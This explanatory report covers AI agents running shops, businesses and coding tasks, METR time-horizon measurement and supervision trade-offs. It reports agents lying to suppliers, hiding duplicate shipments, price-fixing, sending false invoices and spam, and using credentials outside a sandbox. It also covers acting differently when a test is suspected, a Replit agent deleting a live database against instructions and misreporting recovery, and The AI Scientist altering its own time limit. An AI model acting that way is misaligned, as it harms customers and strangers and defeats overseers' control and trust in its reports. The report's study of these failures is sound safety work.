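| Research | Choosing the question | Breaking it into parts | Doing the work | Judging the result |
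|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a template | The system | The system | An automated reviewer |
| AlphaEvolve | People | The system | The system | A scoring function that people wrote |
| August result on zeros | Sumner, though Claude ended up with a narrower result | Claude | Claude | Claude, mathematicians and Lean |
| Riemann proof | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Mostly Claude | Lean, once people had confirmed the statement |
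| Work Claude "leads" at Anthropic | People | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude | People, with help from AI |

In mathematics, people still choose most of the important questions and decide which results matter. They no longer have to check each step of a proof, because Lean can do that. Models can easily produce new conjectures, but Lean cannot identify the interesting ones. Theorem provers that set their own training tasks had the same limitation.

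In fields without an automatic checker, people also do most of the judging. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a system that takes a data set and a broad aim from a scientist, then analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. When other scientists checked statements from its reports, they judged 85.5% of those based on data analysis to be correct, but only 57.9% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. Newer models may well do better, but somebody still has to find the wrong interpretations, which look much like the right ones.

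When AI systems can write papers cheaply, judging the papers becomes the bottleneck. At The AI Scientist's price of $15 a paper, $1,500 buys 100 papers. If an expert needs four hours to check each one, the batch takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. An automated reviewer could reduce those hours, but people would first have to check a sample themselves to learn how often it rejects good papers and accepts bad ones.

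## Agents left to run a shop or write software unsupervised

An agent that runs a shop spends money and makes promises to customers whether or not anyone is checking, so its mistakes can do more harm before review than a bad research paper would. Each decision, such as reordering drinks before they run out, is easy, but it is hard to make thousands of them over weeks or months without losing track.

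### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well an agent can run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can search the web, email wholesalers, check its balance and keep notes. A second agent plays the human worker who stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season and the weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history.

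Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its final net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock. One person did the same task for five hours. These are some of the results:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Sold throughout (67 days) |
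| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet beat the person by a wide margin on average, yet in its worst run it sold nothing at all.

Most of the bad runs began when the agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a "1-second notice" demanding more than $30,000 from a supplier who had delivered the goods.

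A full memory doesn't clearly explain why the agents stopped making sales. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its 30,000-token context window filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test, giving GPT-4o mini a larger window made its results worse. But a correlation based on nine averages can't rule out a role for memory, and the agents did use their notes poorly. Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary every day and never looked one up.

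### A full year in business

Those models and that test are long out of date. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, the agent again starts with $500 but has to keep going for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

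| Model | Multiple of the starting $500 | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 | $5,422 |

The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the early breakdowns are no longer typical of leading systems. For some of them, results also vary less between runs than they used to. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 for Astra, about 7% of its balance, and ±$2,094 for Opus 5, about 19%. Newer models do not always earn more, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

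Running the agent for a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

Ordinary software can still do parts of running a shop better than language-model agents. *AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of vending machines to run, and each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

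The most serious failures of the newer models concern goals. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, so honest mistakes do not explain these cases.

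In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part.

The score depends only on the bank balance, so it does not penalise lying. AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scoring functions for much the same reason. But Andon Labs reports that Astra, the highest scorer, never lied, so a model can score well without lying.

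### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the task to a real office in San Francisco in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small fridge with some baskets on top. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack, change checkout prices and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Under the instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

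Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, lost nearly 20% of the shop's value in about a month, according to Ground News' *Here’s What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it directed payments to an account that did not exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Overnight from 31 March to 1 April, it began to write as if it were a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

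Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase in December. By then, weeks with losses had largely disappeared and the business had machines in New York and London. Claudius ran on Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item and collect money before ordering, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that these changes came together, so nobody can tell how much each one helped. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

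Anthropic also added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

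People could still manipulate the system. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee stepped in. A 1958 US law bans this type of deal. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. In a trial at the Wall Street Journal, agents with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ended up in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

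| Failure | What it concerns | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Money | Much rarer once Claudius could see its costs and had to check prices |
| Bringing back discounts it had just dropped | Memory | Far fewer discounts in the second phase |
| Treating an expected delivery as an actual one | Reading the situation | Leading models now trade for a full simulated year |
| Pleasing customers at the shop's expense | Goals | Staff could still exploit it in December 2025 |
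| Lying to suppliers to get a lower price | Goals | All three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 did it |

Better tools and instructions helped agents most with managing money and remembering information. They help less with pursuing the right goals, because an agent with accurate records can still use them to please the wrong person or tell a convincing lie.

### Real businesses in 2026

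Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the office fridge led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a store in San Francisco where Andon Labs gave an agent built on Claude $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Rent is $7,500 a month, so the $100,000 would last about 13 months if it were spent only on rent. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local news report, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The founders say they opened the store to learn where agents fail, not to make a profit.

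Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* required models to come up with their own businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and that all 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
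| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Astra came first by spending the least, but a business that did nothing would have beaten it. Most new companies can't earn back their advertising costs in three days, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent could eventually run a profitable one.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Another model, Muse, paused itself for over 40 hours. Bottleneck Labs voided the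 invoices but could not recall the emails.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Shop tests show whether an agent can keep working but not how difficult a task it can complete. The nonprofit METR measures the difficulty agents can handle in software and research tasks. It pays people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, notes that people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. Because the mean excludes their times, the hardest tasks may be longer than their official length.

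Models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit. METR fits a curve to the results,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length for people and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

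GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in 2025. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. Estimates at this level are imprecise because even METR's enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimate for the earlier Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

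The published figures also lag behind the models in use, because METR's results page showed no updates after May 2026 when Metavert checked it in October. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

### If agents failed at a constant rate

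Few people would leave important work to an agent that fails half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter standards. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. Then

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h), and therefore t = h × log₂(1/P).

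For a horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives:

| Required success rate | log₂(1/P) | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 52 seconds |

Under the same model, checking along the way nearly halves the expected work. An agent that succeeds at a 10-hour task half the time needs two attempts on average, or 20 hours of work, if someone inspects only the final result. If the task is divided into ten one-hour pieces, each piece has a success rate of (1/2)^0.1, or 93%. With a reliable check after each piece that sends the agent back to the last good state when it fails, each piece takes about 1.07 attempts on average, and the whole task takes 10.7 hours of work. Saved states helped Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge in the same way. The calculation assumes that the checks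 find every mistake and that every mistake can be undone.

Real agents don't fit the model, which predicts that the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. It was about 15% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 7% for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 4.7 hours, but METR's figure was 1 hour and 3 minutes. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than their success on long ones would suggest.

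One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, and each half follows the constant-rate model exactly. Across all tasks, the agent would have a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes, instead of the 77 minutes that the model predicts from 4 hours. It would be far more reliable than its average on some tasks and far less reliable on others, and users could not tell which from a task's length.

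Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, and runs that survive the start may be less likely to fail later. In the first Vending-Bench, four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days, while the fifth reached a high net worth. If the failure rate were constant, early survival would not predict later success, but five runs are too few to tell whether the rate falls.

METR's 80% figure comes from the same fitted curve as its 50% figure, and a few unexpected failures on short tasks can flatten that curve. A 99% horizon is even less certain, because a system with that success rate fails only about once per hundred attempts, so measuring it well would take many hundreds of attempts.

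### How people use coding agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents. The company could follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, but could see only isolated actions by agents that customers had built themselves.

The median stretch of independent work by an agent lasts about 45 seconds, according to a passage that Latent Space quotes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that people were also becoming more willing to let the agent run.

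New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that this share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often. They seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving every step. The agent stops to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Its questions are useful if they come at the right moments, which a count of questions doesn't measure.

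Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted in the Greek Courier, 2026). The staff figures support this for skilled users who know the product. METR's time horizons support it less, because METR tests agents without real-world consequences.

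A single error can matter more than an agent's average performance. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit, reported that it had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would destroy only test data, even if the agent became no more reliable.

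### Staying within bounds

Companies test whether agents respect limits they could break. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement, but a 3.1% risk still matters for an agent that works all day. An agent that faced 50 such situations, each with an independent 3.1% risk, would have a 79% chance of committing at least one violation. Such situations should be much rarer in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately weakened the sandbox.

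Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and breaks the rules in 1% of those, but breaks them in 22% of the others. Its overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 22% = 3.1%.

If the agent suspected a test in only 10% of real situations, its rate in real use would be about 20%. It is equally possible that suspicion makes no difference, in which case 3.1% would be a fair estimate. The overall rate is the same in both cases.

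### How much to leave to agents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The false invoices and spam support this claim, because agents needed only a broad instruction and an unrestricted computer to harm hundreds of strangers. The vending machines support it less, because an agent that can lose at most $500 and some stock is tolerable even if it often fails. The case against full autonomy depends on what an agent has access to, and better average performance does not refute it.

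A second position is to widen autonomy task by task as evidence grows. Project Vend worked roughly like this, since Claudius got new tools and markets while people kept control of purchases. But showing that errors are rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. For one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The approach therefore suits frequent, minor mistakes better than rare disasters. Testers also have to gather new evidence for every model, as the drop in earnings from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 shows.

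Tests of unsupervised agents must count harm separately from success. UA.News' *ИИ-агенты не выполнили более трети попыток повседневных задач* reports that on ShellBench, a test of everyday office and personal tasks, about 10% of attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement. Across all attempts, 15.7% broke one. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to take into account that a child needed collecting from school.

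Others doubt that human supervision works at all. IntuitionLabs reports that Andon Labs' founders call the safety from keeping people in the loop "a mirage". If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a person approves 200 a day, they will see a harmful one about every five days. Approving everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so careful reading is hard to sustain. Another model can't reliably replace the person, as Seymour Cash showed, and the agent's written reasoning may be unfaithful. These are problems with approving every step, but other supervision can still help, as when a person who happened to know the law stopped the onion contract.

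Where people should focus their attention depends partly on how much damage the worst error could do. Suppose one agent fails on 5% of tasks and each failure costs $100 to fix. Its expected loss is $5 per task. Another agent fails on only 0.1% of tasks, but each failure destroys a database worth $1 million, so its expected loss is $1,000 per task. A backup that cuts the damage to $2,000 per failure would reduce the expected loss to $2 per task, while halving the failure rate would reduce it only to $500.

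An agent can reasonably work alone on reversible actions, while payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need a limit or a person's approval. A separate program has to enforce the limits, because an agent may try to change them, as The AI Scientist did with its own time limit. The limits also have to protect other people from losses. Giving each agent only $300 protected Bottleneck Labs from a large loss but did not stop the agents from invoicing strangers for $12,431.
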